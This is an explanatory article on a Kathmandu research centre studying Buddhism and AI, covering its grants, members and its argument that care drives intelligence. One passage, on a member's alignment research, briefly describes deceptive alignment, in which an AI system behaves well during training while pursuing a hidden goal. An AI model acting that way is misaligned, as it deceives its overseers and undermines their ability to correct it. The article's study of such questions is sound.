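# The Center for the Study of Apparent Selves: its founding, people and work in Kathmandu

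## How the Center began and the institute that hosts it

The Center for the Study of Apparent Selves (CSAS) is a small research group in Kathmandu, Nepal, that studies how Buddhism and artificial intelligence can inform each other. The Buddhist scholar Thomas Doctor directs it. Its members are best known for arguing, with the American biologist Michael Levin, that care drives intelligence.

Rangjung Yeshe Institute (RYI, or "the Institute") hosts the Center. The Institute teaches Buddhist philosophy and Himalayan languages inside a Tibetan monastery.

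### The monastery, the Institute and the university

Chökyi Nyima Rinpoche founded the Institute ("Rinpoche" is a title for Tibetan Buddhist teachers). He was born in Tibet in 1951 and fled to India with his family after the Chinese occupation, according to *Chokyi Nyima Rinpoche*, a profile by 84000, a project that translates the Tibetan Buddhist canon into English. In 1974 he joined his parents and a younger brother in Boudhanath, a suburb of Kathmandu. The family established Ka-Nying Shedrub Ling Monastery there. According to the Danish Buddhist centre Gomde, they did so at the command of the sixteenth Karmapa, the head of one of the main Tibetan lineages. Construction ended in 1976, and Chökyi Nyima became abbot at twenty-five.

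Western travellers were passing through Kathmandu in those years, and he soon began to teach them at weekends. According to Miller's *Profile*, a portrait of the Institute for the magazine *Buddhadharma*, he did this because the Karmapa had told him to teach anyone who was interested. He wanted to go further than weekend talks allowed, so he and his brother Tsikey Chokling Rinpoche set up what DharmaSun, a website that carries his talks, describes as a "rudimentary" version of the Institute. Longer study programmes began in 1997, when, according to Tsadra Foundation's *Rangjung Yeshe Institute*, the Institute launched an extended course on the topics of a traditional education in Buddhist philosophy. Tsadra, a Buddhist charity, supported the Institute with grants from 2007 to 2015.

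The Institute could not award recognised degrees by itself. In 2002 it therefore joined with Kathmandu University to set up the Centre for Buddhist Studies (KU-CBS), which now teaches up to the doctorate. (In Rangjung Yeshe Institute's *About Us* the partnership begins in 2001; perhaps the two sides agreed a year before the centre opened.)

The Institute combines Western and Tibetan styles of teaching. Joanne Larson, its programme director, explained the difference to Miller using Madhyamaka, the "Middle Way" school of Buddhist philosophy. Larson taught it the Western way, leading students through several texts and asking where the school came from and how Tibetans interpreted it. A khenpo, a Tibetan monastic professor, would teach a single text in depth. The Institute likens itself to a divinity school and wants its graduates to be practitioners as well as scholars. A project that treats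 Buddhist doctrine as a source of ideas for building machines, as well as a subject for historians, is less unusual there than it would be in most departments of religion.

### What the name means

The term "apparent selves" comes from the Buddhist teaching of no-self, which holds that however carefully one searches a person, one finds no single, lasting, controlling self. In Buddhistdoor Global's *Building Bodhisattvas* (2024), Doctor describes the self that this teaching denies as a permanent, indivisible agent.

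The classic illustration is a chariot. In an old Buddhist dialogue, the monk Nāgasena asks a king who has arrived by chariot whether the chariot is its axle, its wheels or its yoke. The king says no each time, and agrees that there is no chariot apart from these parts. He did arrive in a chariot, but the word is a convenient name for parts that work together. Nāgasena holds that his own name is likewise a label for a body, feelings, perceptions and so on, with no separate owner behind them. Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues (2022), in *Biology, Buddhism, and AI*, the Center's best-known paper, cite the parable as a description of living things. They point out that a caterpillar's brain is rapidly remodelled into the very different brain of a butterfly, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed inner self that persists.

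An apparent self is a self as it appears and functions in experience, with no lasting self behind it. The king's chariot is apparent in this sense, and it still carries him. Doctor and colleagues call the supposed inner controller "mere appearance", without any causal power. The bodily and mental processes that make up the person still have effects, so the Center's name does not imply that people are hallucinations.

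They also argue against the controller. If I had perfect control over my next thought, I would have to know exactly what I was going to think before I thought it. But then I would already have thought it, and every new thought would be a repeat. Otherwise, each thought would need an earlier act of control, which would need another before it, without end. They conclude that moment-to-moment control of one's own mind is incoherent, though over time a person can take up practices that change what kinds of thought tend to arise. This quick argument works only against a very demanding idea of control. A driver steers a car without foreseeing every inch of the road, and someone who keeps their mind on a sum may be exercising only that kind of control. Still, the demanding idea is roughly the one that no-self is meant to deny.

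The term "bodhisattva" also recurs in everything the Center has written. In Mahāyāna Buddhism, the broad branch to which the Tibetan schools belong, a bodhisattva is someone who has vowed to reach full awakening for the benefit of all sentient beings. This connects to no-self because a person who stops believing in their own special self loses the reason for putting it first. Their care then extends to what Doctor and colleagues call "all apparent individuals", a phrase that comes close to explaining the Center's name. This raises the question of whether there is anyone to care for if no individual is real. Doctor and colleagues acknowledge this as a long-standing problem in Buddhist philosophy and hope to contribute to the discussion, but they don't claim to have settled it.

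The other term, diverse intelligences, means the study of intelligence in any form, including cells, animals, machines and hybrids. It is also a funding theme. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *The Brilliance of the Living World* emphasizes living things and the emotional, social and intuitive capacities that IQ does not measure. The Center's authors extend the term to software and engineered tissue. This shared interest brought the Center its first funding.

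### The first grant

The Center's founding date is undocumented. The earliest firm date is the start of a grant from Templeton World Charity Foundation, one of the charities that the investor John Templeton set up. The foundation's *Where Selves Are Mere Appearance* lists grant number 0470 as a $233,496 award that ran from 1 March 2020 to 1 August 2022, with Thomas Doctor as director. The money went to Rangjung Yeshe Institute Foundation, Inc. The plan was to apply the Buddhist view that things exist through their relations, and not through some enduring essence, to practical questions about AI, mainly through a handbook.

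The foundation's description names the Center as the group that would do this work. The description is undated, so it does not prove that the Center existed on 1 March 2020. The Center may have been only a title on an application at that point.

The sum comes to about $8,050 a month over 29 months, which might pay for one academic in the United States. The Center soon presented a team of four, all of whom had posts or businesses elsewhere. From the beginning, people seem to have worked on the project alongside other jobs.

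Rangjung Yeshe Institute reported in *New partnership with the Center for the Study of Apparent Selves* that it had "agreed to host" the Center, headed by Doctor, a former student and member of its faculty. The notice is undated, but it advertises a webinar on Tuesday 17 November, and during the grant's term that date fell on a Tuesday only in 2020. The hosting arrangement was therefore public within eight and a half months of the grant's start. Over the webinar's two evenings, the four members were to discuss what the absence of essence means for cognitive science, AI and internet technology, and then how it bears on compassion.

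The grant had gone to the Institute's own charity from the start, and the Center's director already taught at the Institute, so the two were less separate than the words "partnership" and "agreed to host" suggest. Most likely, Doctor obtained the grant through the charity, the project took a name, and the Institute then gave it a formal home, but nobody involved has confirmed this sequence. The Institute also did not explain what hosting meant, which could be anything from salaries and supervision to the use of an address.

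### Four bodies that are easy to confuse

Templeton World Charity Foundation provided the funding. The Institute called it "the Templeton Foundation", which a reader could easily mistake for its larger sister, the John Templeton Foundation. The funding did not imply endorsement, since the funder's grant descriptions carry a disclaimer that the opinions in them are not necessarily its own.

The money went to Rangjung Yeshe Institute Foundation, Inc., a tax-exempt 501(c)(3) charity that Charity Navigator's *Rangjung Yeshe Institute Foundation Inc* places in Leggett, California. The foundation exists largely to pass money on. Rangjung Yeshe Institute's *Donate* states that all donations go through it and that American donors can deduct them from tax. The foundation's name on the grant therefore shows how the money reached Kathmandu and is not evidence of a research office in California.

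The Institute, which hosts the Center, is a Nepali non-governmental organisation. Kathmandu University is less closely connected to the Center than it might appear. Under the agreement that the university and the Institute renewed in 2017, the university approves courses, sets the assessment policy, holds the examinations and issues the certificates (Kathmandu University, 2021). It also helps staff and students get visas and research permits. The Institute covers all costs, pays the university's fees, owns all the property and would be left with the debts if the programme collapsed. Doctor was one of the Institute's representatives on the management committee, which Chökyi Nyima Rinpoche chaired.

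All of this concerns KU-CBS, the degree-granting centre. The agreement predates the Center's first grant by about three years, and nothing in it would make a separately funded research group at the Institute part of the university. It does provide for a "Buddhist Studies Graduate Research Centre", but that is a different body. In their 2022 list of affiliations, Doctor and colleagues put the university's name beside KU-CBS and placed the Center under the Institute alone. The Center is therefore not a Kathmandu University research centre, although its director helped to oversee one. The degree partnership has lasted, and Kathmandu University's *Center for Buddhist Studies* still directs applicants to the Institute, under a banner for the August 2026 intake.

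### Later money and the question of legal form

Templeton World Charity Foundation made two more grants. According to its *Care as the Driver of Intelligence*, the second was $100,000 for a workshop in Nepal, again to the Institute's American charity with Doctor as director. It ran from 22 August 2022, three weeks after the first grant ended, to 14 August 2023, and brought the total to $333,496. The third ran from 28 July 2023 to 28 June 2024 and was to develop the Center's model of care and work towards an AI agent with the characteristics of a bodhisattva. No funder after June 2024 has been found.

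The third grant, Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Human Flourishing through Models of Care and Intelligence*, is the only one that lists the Center itself as the institution, instead of the American charity. Foundations normally make grants to bodies that can legally hold money, so the Center may have registered somewhere by the middle of 2023. Or somebody may only have entered the project's name where the charity's had been before. No registration, charter or board has surfaced in Nepal or the United States, and the grant entry alone is weak evidence that the Center is an independent organisation.

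The Center remained closely tied to the Institute, whatever its legal form. Rangjung Yeshe Institute's *Center for the Study of Apparent Selves (CSAS), Announcement of First Publication*, a notice about a collection of essays that grew out of a 2022 workshop, describes the Center as "Kathmandu-based" and lists Doctor as both Director of the Center and Principal of the Institute. Chökyi Nyima Rinpoche worked with the Center's scholars on the essays. Greg Whiteside had been the Institute's Principal in 2017, but by the time of the notice Doctor ran both organizations, so it is hard to see the Institute as an outside check on the Center's work.

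### YHouse, a possible origin of the team

YHouse, an institute in Manhattan for the study of awareness, may explain how a Buddhist scholar in Kathmandu came to work with an AI researcher in Japan. One of its founders introduced it as a new venture in Scientific American's *Fresh Ideas for Chasing Consciousness* in 2016. By its own account, YHouse began running weekly talks and workshops that autumn.

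YHouse listed Doctor as a researcher whose home institution was the Institute in Kathmandu. It also listed Olaf Witkowski, later one of the Center's two lead research scientists, as "Research Architect". His job was to coordinate research across all of YHouse, and he held a fellowship in Tokyo at the same time. The listings are undated, but YHouse was advertising a summer school in Osaka in 2017, so they probably date from around then, about three years before the first Templeton grant.

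Two of YHouse's five research "modules", taken together, were also close to what the Center proposed to do in 2020. One was on AI and the future of technology. The other, on philosophy, aimed to bring scholars and practitioners of contemplative traditions together with cognitive scientists, and to draw insights from ancient Asian traditions that modern science could use.

However, a shared listing is weak evidence that the two worked together. YHouse wrote at the time that it hosted researchers and would "soon employ" them, so being listed on its site did not mean that someone worked in its Manhattan office. Witkowski's coordinating job makes it likely that the two knew of each other, but there is no record of either of them, the Center or the funder saying that the Center grew out of YHouse. The team may still have originated there.

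## The people and what ties each of them to the Center

Like Doctor and Witkowski, Elizaveta Solomonova, a cognitive scientist on the Center's first team, had worked at YHouse. She was a research scientist there, according to Mind & Life's *Elizaveta Solomonova*, a profile that seems to date from about 2017. Of the Center's first four members, only Bill Duane, a former Google executive, has no known link to YHouse. PhilPeople's *Olaf Witkowski* also lists Witkowski as a co-founder of both YHouse and the Center. These links make a common origin look more likely than it did from two listings, though the evidence is still circumstantial.

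### A team in four countries

In November 2020 Rangjung Yeshe Institute named Doctor as the Center's director, Witkowski and Solomonova as lead research scientists, and Duane as strategy and implementation lead. They held a webinar that month. Witkowski worked in Japan, Solomonova was based in Montreal, and Duane's consulting firm is in San Francisco.

The nine addresses on the paper that Doctor and colleagues published in May 2022 are just as scattered. Only KU-CBS and the Center itself are in Kathmandu. The others are Cross Labs in Kyoto, two universities in Tokyo, McGill University in Montreal, Duane's firm, and two research institutes in the Boston area where Michael Levin works. The four members of the Center share the Kathmandu addresses, while Levin is listed at neither.

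The paper prints Witkowski's and Solomonova's e-mail addresses beside the Center and Doctor's and Duane's beside KU-CBS, but this is probably weak evidence of a further split. Doctor was the Center's director at the time, and journals often print an author's e-mail address only beside the first of several affiliations. Duane's place at KU-CBS is explained by his research fellowship at Kathmandu University, which he held as part of his work for the Center, according to Rangjung Yeshe Institute's *Panelists for the 12th International Symposium*, a set of speakers' biographies.

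The Center sponsored that symposium, which took place in Kathmandu on 16 and 17 November 2024 (Rangjung Yeshe Institute's *The 12th RYI International Symposium* (2024)). The biographies are the fullest later list of the Center's members. Everyone listed had other work, so the Center is more like a long-running collaboration than a laboratory with staff on site.

### Thomas Doctor

Doctor came to Ka-Nying Shedrub Ling Monastery from Denmark in 1989. According to DharmaSun, Chökyi Nyima Rinpoche let him use a small cement house in the compound, where lamas and khenpos often dropped in to talk. He learned spoken and classical Tibetan this way, and his teacher then encouraged him to return to university. He earned a BA and an MA in Tibetan Studies at Copenhagen and a doctorate in Buddhist Studies at Lausanne.

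Doctor specializes in the Madhyamaka school. He translated *Ornament of Reason*, a Tibetan commentary by Mabja Jangchub Tsöndrü on the school's founding text, and *Speech of Delight*, Ju Mipham's commentary on a later Indian work. YHouse's *Thomas Doctor* also lists his own book about Mabja, *Reason and Experience in Tibetan Buddhism*. The first Templeton grant was for applying to AI the school's central view that things exist only through their relations. Doctor therefore brought the Center its starting idea as well as its connection to the Institute.

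The Center's interest in bodhisattvas also fits his earlier work. Rangjung Yeshe Institute's *Welcome Dr. Thomas Doctor as the New Principal* gives his main research interests as the "pāramitā and mantra views and practices" of India and Tibet. The pāramitās are the perfections, such as generosity and patience, in which a bodhisattva trains, and mantra here means tantric Buddhism.

None of the other three original members trained as a scholar of Buddhist texts. Solomonova has studied meditation scientifically and Duane is a practising Buddhist, but neither is a specialist in Madhyamaka. The early joint work therefore relied heavily on Doctor for its account of Buddhist doctrine and on his colleagues for the computing and biology.

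Doctor was an associate professor at the Institute in November 2020 and became Principal of KU-CBS in 2024. He was both Principal and director of the Center when he lectured in Hong Kong on 7 November 2024, according to the HKU Centre of Buddhist Studies' *Buddhism and AI* (2024). In the lecture, he used the Center as a case study of how Buddhist scholars and AI researchers can work together.

He has since taken on a third role, as AI Strategic Consultant to the translation project 84000. According to 84000's profile *Thomas H. Doctor*, his job is to develop projects that bring ideas from the Tibetan canon into discussions of AI safety, ethics and alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend). Another 84000 profile, *Dr. Thomas Doctor*, describes him as "new to this role" after fifteen years of translating for the project. Neither profile is dated, but his biographies from November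 2024 describe his work for 84000 only as translating, so he probably became its consultant in late 2024 or 2025.

Both profiles still list Doctor as director of the Center, which is the latest evidence that he runs it. They also show that he now works on Buddhism and AI for two organisations, so an event on the subject that involves him is not necessarily the Center's. The AI workshop in San Francisco in July 2025, for example, was an 84000 event.

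### Olaf Witkowski

Witkowski works on artificial life, the study of living systems by building things that behave like them, often in software. In a typical experiment, a researcher fills a simulated world with simple agents, lets them interact and reproduce over many generations, and watches whether signalling or cooperation appears without being programmed. Witkowski earned his doctorate in computer science at the University of Tokyo under Takashi Ikegami, working on collective intelligence and neuroevolution, the use of mutation and selection to improve artificial neural networks.

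This gave the Center a way to explore a question about Buddhist ethics through computer simulation. In an undated podcast, Be Here Now Network's *Walking Each Other Home with Mirabai Bush*, Duane talked about populating "toy universes" with AI agents and wondered what would happen if some of them were bodhisattvas, able to expand their care without limit. Duane did not credit this idea to Witkowski, but simulated worlds of this kind are Witkowski's field.

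In November 2020 Witkowski was research director of Cross Labs, an AI research institute in Kyoto, and was affiliated with the University of Tokyo and the Tokyo Institute of Technology. By November 2024 Rangjung Yeshe Institute described him as the founding director of Cross Labs and a co-founder of the Center, where his title was now AI Lead Scientist. He was also president of the International Society for Artificial Life and a board director of Cross Compass, an AI company in Tokyo.

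His most recent position is at Cognisee, an American AI start-up, which announced him as its co-founder and chief scientist on 14 May 2026 and said he had already been collaborating with it for a year (Cognisee, 2026). He leads its research on systems meant to learn from the unwritten judgment of experts, which is presumably a demanding job. Cognisee did not mention the Center, but it also did not mention Cross Labs, the institute he founded, so the omission doesn't show that he has left the Center.

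### Elizaveta Solomonova

Solomonova studies dreams. Her first degree, from McGill, was in art history and psychology. She then wrote a master's thesis at the University of Montreal on agency in dreams and the memories they draw on. Her doctorate there combined psychiatry and philosophy. According to Topological Media Lab's *Individualized PhD*, she was examining bodily experience in dreams and waking life, focusing on the sensation of movement. One of her supervisors worked in psychiatry at Montreal and the other in design at Concordia University.

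Mind & Life lists neurophenomenology as her main interest. Researchers in this field combine brain measurements with people's careful descriptions of their own experience, and treat those descriptions as data. Dreams are a fitting subject for a group that studies apparent selves, because a dreamer usually seems to have a body, to stand somewhere and to want things while the actual body lies still in bed. The self in the dream can act, for example by running from a tiger, though nobody would look for a lasting thing behind it.

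Solomonova said the project interested her because designing a mind could teach people about their own. She told the podcast's host that Buddhist practice is already an attempt to redesign one's mind. People have to unlearn a narrow and reactive view of themselves, and she asked what it would be like to build a being that never had it. This motive is different from wanting safer AI, though both can lead to the same experiments.

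She was a postdoctoral fellow in McGill's Neurophilosophy Lab in November 2020 and a researcher there in November 2024, when she was still a member of the Center. The 2024 biography gives her no title at the Center, so it is unclear whether she was still a lead research scientist. An undated profile on the research network Loop, *Elizaveta Solomonova*, lists her as a researcher at McGill and a lecturer at Concordia, also in Montreal. There is no known record of her work with the Center in 2025 or 2026.

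### Bill Duane

Duane spent nine years as an engineering executive at Google, leading the teams that kept the infrastructure running for web search and later for Gmail, Docs and Calendar as they grew worldwide. He then became curious about burnout and spent another five years there as "Superintendent of Wellbeing", a role he created. He now runs a consulting firm and has taught workshops on innovation and AI at Stanford's design institute.

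He was the Center's strategy and implementation lead in November 2020, and still had that title when the law firm Perkins Coie interviewed him in May 2021 for its *Is the Future of AI Buddhist* (2021). His 2024 biography gives his title as Director of Strategy and Implementation. It also says that a "two-year Templeton Foundation grant" funds the work, which fits the first grant but neither of the later ones, which each lasted about a year. That part was probably written before August 2022 and reused, so he may have had the newer title before 2024. Still, the 2024 programme lists him as one of the Center's members.

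Duane seems to have been the one who explained the group's ideas in terms familiar to engineers. On the podcast with Solomonova, he restated *dukkha*, the Buddhist term usually translated as suffering, in biological terms as the state of an organism that lacks what it thinks it needs. He then described compassion as an optimisation problem. An agent that cares only about itself will settle on whatever is best for it locally, even if this harms others. An agent with a wider circle of care treats harm to others as harm to itself, so it looks for solutions that are better overall.

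Duane's everyday example is the difference between thinking "I'm stuck in traffic" and thinking "I am traffic". A driver who thinks the first may block a junction to gain a few metres, while one who thinks the second can see that the blocked junction is part of the jam. He gave the example in *Programming Compassion Into AI, "Bodhi Chitta," & Surviving Tech*, a Human Recovery Lab podcast episode of 6 May 2026, so he was still arguing for the Center's ideas well after its last known grant. The episode's notes introduce him through his career at Google and don't mention the Center.

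### Michael Levin

Levin was not on the team that the Institute presented in 2020. The 2022 paper lists only the Allen Discovery Center at Tufts University and the Wyss Institute at Harvard as his affiliations, which is the main reason to call him a collaborator rather than a member in 2022. The two sides stayed in touch, and Tufts lists a recording of Levin from 9 May 2023 under the names of Cross Labs and the Center.

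In November 2024, Rangjung Yeshe Institute introduced him as the Center's "Developmental Biology and Regenerative Medicine Lead", on a panel whose speakers described themselves as members. He had therefore gone from co-author to named lead within two and a half years of the paper. "Collaborator" still describes him well, since his laboratory, his professorship and nearly all his research are at Tufts. Witkowski and Solomonova also work mainly elsewhere, in Japan and Montreal, but unlike him they belonged to the Center from its first public appearance.

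Levin has degrees in computer science and biology, and a doctorate from Harvard. His graduate work was on how an embryo develops left and right sides, and *Nature* later chose it as a milestone in developmental biology, according to ACM's *Michael Levin*. He now studies how groups of cells solve problems together.

The problem they solve most often is building a body. A salamander that loses a leg grows another, and the growth stops when the leg is complete. The tissue somehow detects the difference between its present shape and the right one, and grows to reduce it. Levin studies the electrical side of this process. Cells throughout the body, not only nerve cells, have channels that let charged particles through their membranes, and they can pass electrical signals to their neighbours. The resulting networks help steer growth, and Doctor and colleagues describe them as holding "pattern memories"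 of the form to be built.

Levin treats this as goal-directed behaviour. An animal moves through ordinary space to reach food, and a group of cells moves through the space of possible anatomies to reach a particular body. In both cases, intelligence is the ability to reach the goal when circumstances change or something gets in the way. This definition doesn't require a brain, so it can cover a bacterium, a dog or a computer program. Levin can then compare these agents by the size, in space and time, of the largest goals they can pursue, which he calls the cognitive light cone.

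This gave the Center a scientific account of agents that pursue goals with nobody in charge, as when a salamander regrows a leg without any single cell directing the process. Doctor's Buddhist sources describe people in a similar way, which explains why a regeneration biologist and a translator of Tibetan philosophy had a subject to write about together. Doctor and colleagues regard intelligence as a matter of degree, and they need only mechanical, self-correcting goals, without any high-level self-awareness. They therefore accept in part a sceptic's comparison with a thermostat, which also closes the gap between a present state and a target, though few people would call it intelligent.

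### Newer members, and whether anyone has left

Two more people appeared as members at the 2024 symposium, both without titles. Iman Gurung trained in medicine at Peking University and earned a doctorate at Cambridge on how the voltage across a cell's membrane controls the cell's signalling, which is close to Levin's subject. He returned to Nepal after the April 2015 earthquake and coordinated relief work for the government. By 2024 he was advising politicians and investing in hydropower. He was the Center's second member in Nepal, but not a full-time researcher.

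Paul Colognese is an independent researcher in AI alignment with a doctorate in mathematics from the University of Warwick. He works on a theory of agents and their goals, aiming to detect and control the goals inside AI systems. One of his concerns is deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training while pursuing some other goal. The original team had an artificial-life researcher and a former software executive, but no specialist in this problem.

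No member has publicly announced a departure. For everyone but Doctor, however, the last firm evidence of membership is the symposium of November 2024.

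## The Center's argument that care drives intelligence

The argument has a precursor in *True Love for the Artificial?*, an article in which Doctor (2020) asked what people should believe about virtual beings and how they should treat them.

Buddhists teach that people lack a real self, and that the illusion-like nature of things is a reason for universal care. Many people hold a similar view of AI systems and characters in virtual reality, assuming that they are mere appearance with no real mind behind them, but conclude that there is nobody to care about. On the Buddhist view, lacking a real self can't disqualify a machine from care, because people lack one too. Doctor ended by suggesting that people could test whether such doctrines are practically relevant in a world of AI and virtual reality.

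The Buddhist view that no being has a self removes one reason for excluding machines from moral concern, but it doesn't give a reason to include any of them. Buddhists direct their care at sentient beings, and a character in a video game may have no feelings as well as no self. Someone who accepts the no-self view still has to find out which apparent beings can suffer.

### Stress, care and intelligence

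In 2022 Doctor and colleagues turned to the idea that machines, along with cells and animals, might themselves care. Their conceptual paper in the journal *Entropy* reports no experiment.

The Center first defines stress as the gap between the state a system is in and the state that would be best for it. A bacterium low on sugar is under stress in this sense, and so is a person with a toothache. The Center then defines care as concern for relieving stress, and intelligence as the degree to which a system can identify stress and seek to relieve it.

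Stress makes a system spend energy on closing the gap between its current state and its goal. A system that monitors only itself has few such gaps to close. If it also monitors others and treats their stress as its own, it takes on more and larger problems. Doctor and colleagues conclude that this "necessarily" makes the system more intelligent. The effect reinforces itself, because a more intelligent system is better at noticing other agents and what troubles them.

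Their most detailed example comes from Levin's field. Neighbouring cells can join through gap junctions, tiny channels that let molecules pass straight from one cell's interior to the next. If an injury causes a spike of calcium in one cell and the calcium spreads, the next cell can't tell its neighbour's injury from its own, because nothing about the calcium shows where it came from. The cells now share the information, and none of them can harm a neighbour without soon being affected itself. A single cell aims only to become two cells, but a joined group can build an organ. The cells are still as selfish as before, but they now serve the whole group as a larger self. In their account of cancer, cells that lose these connections may go back to pursuing their own survival and treat the rest of the body as outside territory.

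This example is weak evidence that wider concern made the cells more capable. The cells also gained a communication network, which may explain both their wider concern and their greater ability. The network lets them detect each other's injuries and store and process more information than one cell could.

### The two light cones

Levin's cognitive light cone marks the limits of a system's goals in space and time. The name comes from physics, where an event's light cone contains everything that a signal from the event could reach and everything from which a signal could have reached it. Doctor and colleagues give a bacterium a tiny cognitive light cone because it manages the sugar around it with only a little memory and foresight. A dog's is larger, though a dog probably can't care about something that will happen 100 miles away in two months. A human can work towards things that will happen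 after their own death.

The authors then distinguish two cones. The physical light cone contains the states a system could reach from its present one, or could have come from. The care light cone contains the states the system cares about. The two overlap only partly, because a person may care about events too distant to influence and ignore many things they could easily do.

They illustrate this with chess. Each point in the diagram is a position on the board, and the physical cone contains every position that legal moves can lead to or could have come from. The care cone might contain positions in which the player delivers checkmate. A player may still hope for a ladder mate, in which two heavy pieces drive the king to the edge of the board, after losing the rooks and queen it requires. That position is inside the care cone but outside the physical one. A win many moves away may be inside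 the physical cone but outside the care cone, because the player can't see that far ahead.

This last case is a problem for the argument because the player's ability limits their care, whereas care was supposed to drive ability. A player who learns to calculate further ahead gets a larger care cone, but caring about distant positions doesn't by itself help anyone see them.

The example also does not distinguish wanting a position from considering it. A good player considers many positions in which they lose, without wanting them. Doctor and colleagues write that a perfect player's care cone would cover every possible board. This makes sense only if caring means considering, because someone who wanted every position equally would have no reason to prefer any move.

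The same problem affects their main comparison, between a tick, a human and someone who has taken the bodhisattva vow. The tick has a small care cone, and the human's is bigger but still limited, even for a person who plans space travel for distant generations. For the person who has taken the vow, the physical cone stays limited while care fills the whole diagram, because the vow covers all beings everywhere and at all times. Yet the authors also state that goals cease to exist when the care cone covers every possible state. Taken literally, this would leave the bodhisattva with no goals. The best repair is probably to say that a bodhisattva cares about every being but not about every state equally, and still has goals because they would rather see each being flourish than suffer.

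### The SCI loop and technology as a partner

*Toward an ethics of autopoietic technology* (2023), published in *BioSystems*, arranges the definitions in a cycle. An autopoietic system continually produces and maintains itself, as a living cell does. The paper models all such systems, whether biological, technological or mixed, as stress-care-intelligence (SCI) loops. The system perceives a mismatch between what is and what should be, cares about it and looks for a response, then repeats the process with the next mismatch.

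Doctor writes in Buddhistdoor Global that such a loop grows if the system seeks out new stress, holds steady if it only maintains its position, and shrinks if it avoids stress. Loops can also merge or split. An SCI loop is an individual only because of how it behaves, so the model does not require a lasting self.

Stress can pass from one loop to another, as Doctor and colleagues had already described using machine learning. A programmer who wants to find pictures of cats labels some examples and trains a program on them. A loss function turns the programmer's problem into a number that measures how far the program's answers are from the right ones, and training reduces that number. A problem can also pass back to the programmer when feedback from the program shows that something has gone wrong. Doctor and colleagues hope to build artificial "Bodhisattva agents" on exchanges of this kind.

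They acknowledge that the two systems need a protocol so that the second system's response to the signal helps the first. Much of the difficulty is in ensuring this. For example, if most of the cats in the pictures are on sofas, the program can reduce its error by detecting sofas. Its stress falls, but the programmer still can't find cats.

*Toward an ethics of autopoietic technology* concludes from these transfers that technology is a partner in a rich relationship, where integration and mutual respect should be the default. This is a big step, because a driver and a fuel gauge also exchange signals about a problem, and few people think they owe the gauge respect. The paper finds a link between facts and ethics in every agent's response to what "should be". But what "should be" for a thermostat is only a temperature setting, and a person who opens a window does not wrong the thermostat.

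The 2022 paper's more specific rule is that our moral duty to a being should depend on how much care it can show to others, now or potentially. This avoids judging beings by what they are made of. However, it seems to give a solitary animal that suffers a weaker claim than a sociable one, which fits badly with a vow to help all sentient beings.

### Doctor's case against simply aligning AI with human values

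Doctor applied the model to AI alignment in Buddhistdoor Global, before a conference in Taipei. He objects that humanity has no coherent set of values for AI systems to match, since people both create and destroy, and care inconsistently for each other and the environment. Even one person struggles to list what they want without contradiction. He therefore proposes modeling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's, on the bodhisattva. Such a system would pursue the flourishing of all beings and keep learning to do so.

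Levin has come to a related view. In *Short thoughts on AI alignment*, he compares alignment to old questions about raising children who may surpass their parents, and thinks that humans must improve themselves "if we're to align anything, or be worthy of aligning with".

Doctor is right that "human values" is too vague to serve as a target, but the bodhisattva ideal is also a human value, and many people don't hold it. He answers that its principles of compassion and knowledge are universal, but agreement on compassion doesn't settle what to do when two beings' needs conflict. If a parasite can flourish only inside a child, a machine that gives neither ultimate priority still has to choose between them. It also has to decide what counts as flourishing, and people who disagree with its decisions may want the power to correct it.

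In *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment* (2025), Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues share Doctor's wish for AI with a morality of its own, but they warn that rigid moral axioms can be destructive in new situations. Their remedy, like his, is the Buddhist idea of emptiness, which they take to mean that goals and values depend on context and are only approximate. A system that held its goals loosely might accept correction more easily, but it might also become less committed to care, and both proposals depend on that commitment.

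### Whether the definitions assume the conclusion

No published critique of the 2022 paper has surfaced, but the paper anticipates some objections, and its text suggests answers to others.

The argument's most basic problem is that it is circular. Doctor and colleagues compare intelligences by the size of the goals they can pursue, and they use the same boundary to mark what a system can care about. Widening care then widens intelligence by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. If intelligence instead meant skill at solving problems, the claim would be interesting but would need evidence. A person who starts to worry about famine on another continent, for example, has a larger goal but knows no more about farming than before.

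The Center's own sketches show that the extent of a person's care isn't the same as its quality. One depicts a "chauvinist", who settles most questions about the future with a one-sided story about the deep past. His care covers a great stretch of time, but that is hardly a sign of superior intelligence.

"Biology, Buddhism, and AI: Care as the Driver of Intelligence" defends its definition of intelligence on the grounds that every such definition simplifies. It describes its aims as practical first and philosophical second, and accepts that other frameworks could start from something other than goals. This is fair, since people may define a term in whatever way helps them. But a definition can't also support the prediction that care will lead to AGI, which the paper does label a hypothesis.

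In the Buddhistdoor Global article, Doctor makes the problem harder by adding that ignoring stress is also a way of caring about it. If attending to a problem and ignoring it both count as care, then every system cares, and no case could count against the theory. The useful part of his model is the more specific claim that systems that seek out problems become more capable than systems that avoid them, because researchers could test that claim and find it false.

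### What a vow changes

According to Doctor and colleagues, simply making the bodhisattva commitment expands a person's sphere of concern from finite to infinite, and "care translates into intelligence". But they concede that the person will probably notice no change at the ceremony, and that their mind will go on much "just as before". If intelligence is the capacity to find and relieve stress, the vow has not yet increased the person's intelligence.

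The argument is easier to defend as a claim about what happens after a person takes the vow. The vow begins a long course of training, and someone who has promised to help everyone always has a reason to keep learning. The Center also expects greater intelligence to bring more problems into view, so it can never bring lasting peace. A person who has gladly accepted an endless task may be less likely to give up when new problems appear.

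This is plausible, but other ambitions can motivate people too. To show that care has a special role, Doctor and colleagues compare the bodhisattva with someone who vows only to know everything. They suspect that this person would be too passive, because wanting knowledge doesn't include a drive to change anything. But people who want knowledge do change a great deal, as when physicists build particle accelerators and biologists rearrange embryos. A better test would compare people who take the vow with people who make equally demanding commitments for other reasons, and follow both for years.

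### Māra, and capable systems that care about little

Doctor and colleagues raise the objection that if wide care makes a mind intelligent, a mind that cared about everyone and wished them harm should be intelligent too. Their example is Māra, the "Buddhist devil" who tried to distract the Buddha on the eve of his awakening. Māra wants nothing for himself and aims to prevent every being from awakening, so his concern is as universal as the bodhisattva's.

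They answer that Māra only wants things to stay as they are, with everyone suffering, while the bodhisattva wants endless transformation. Keeping things as they are should require less measuring and modifying, and so less intelligence. *the asymmetry*, an essay that draws on the paper, goes much further and finds a formal reason in the light cone for why good has more depth than evil.

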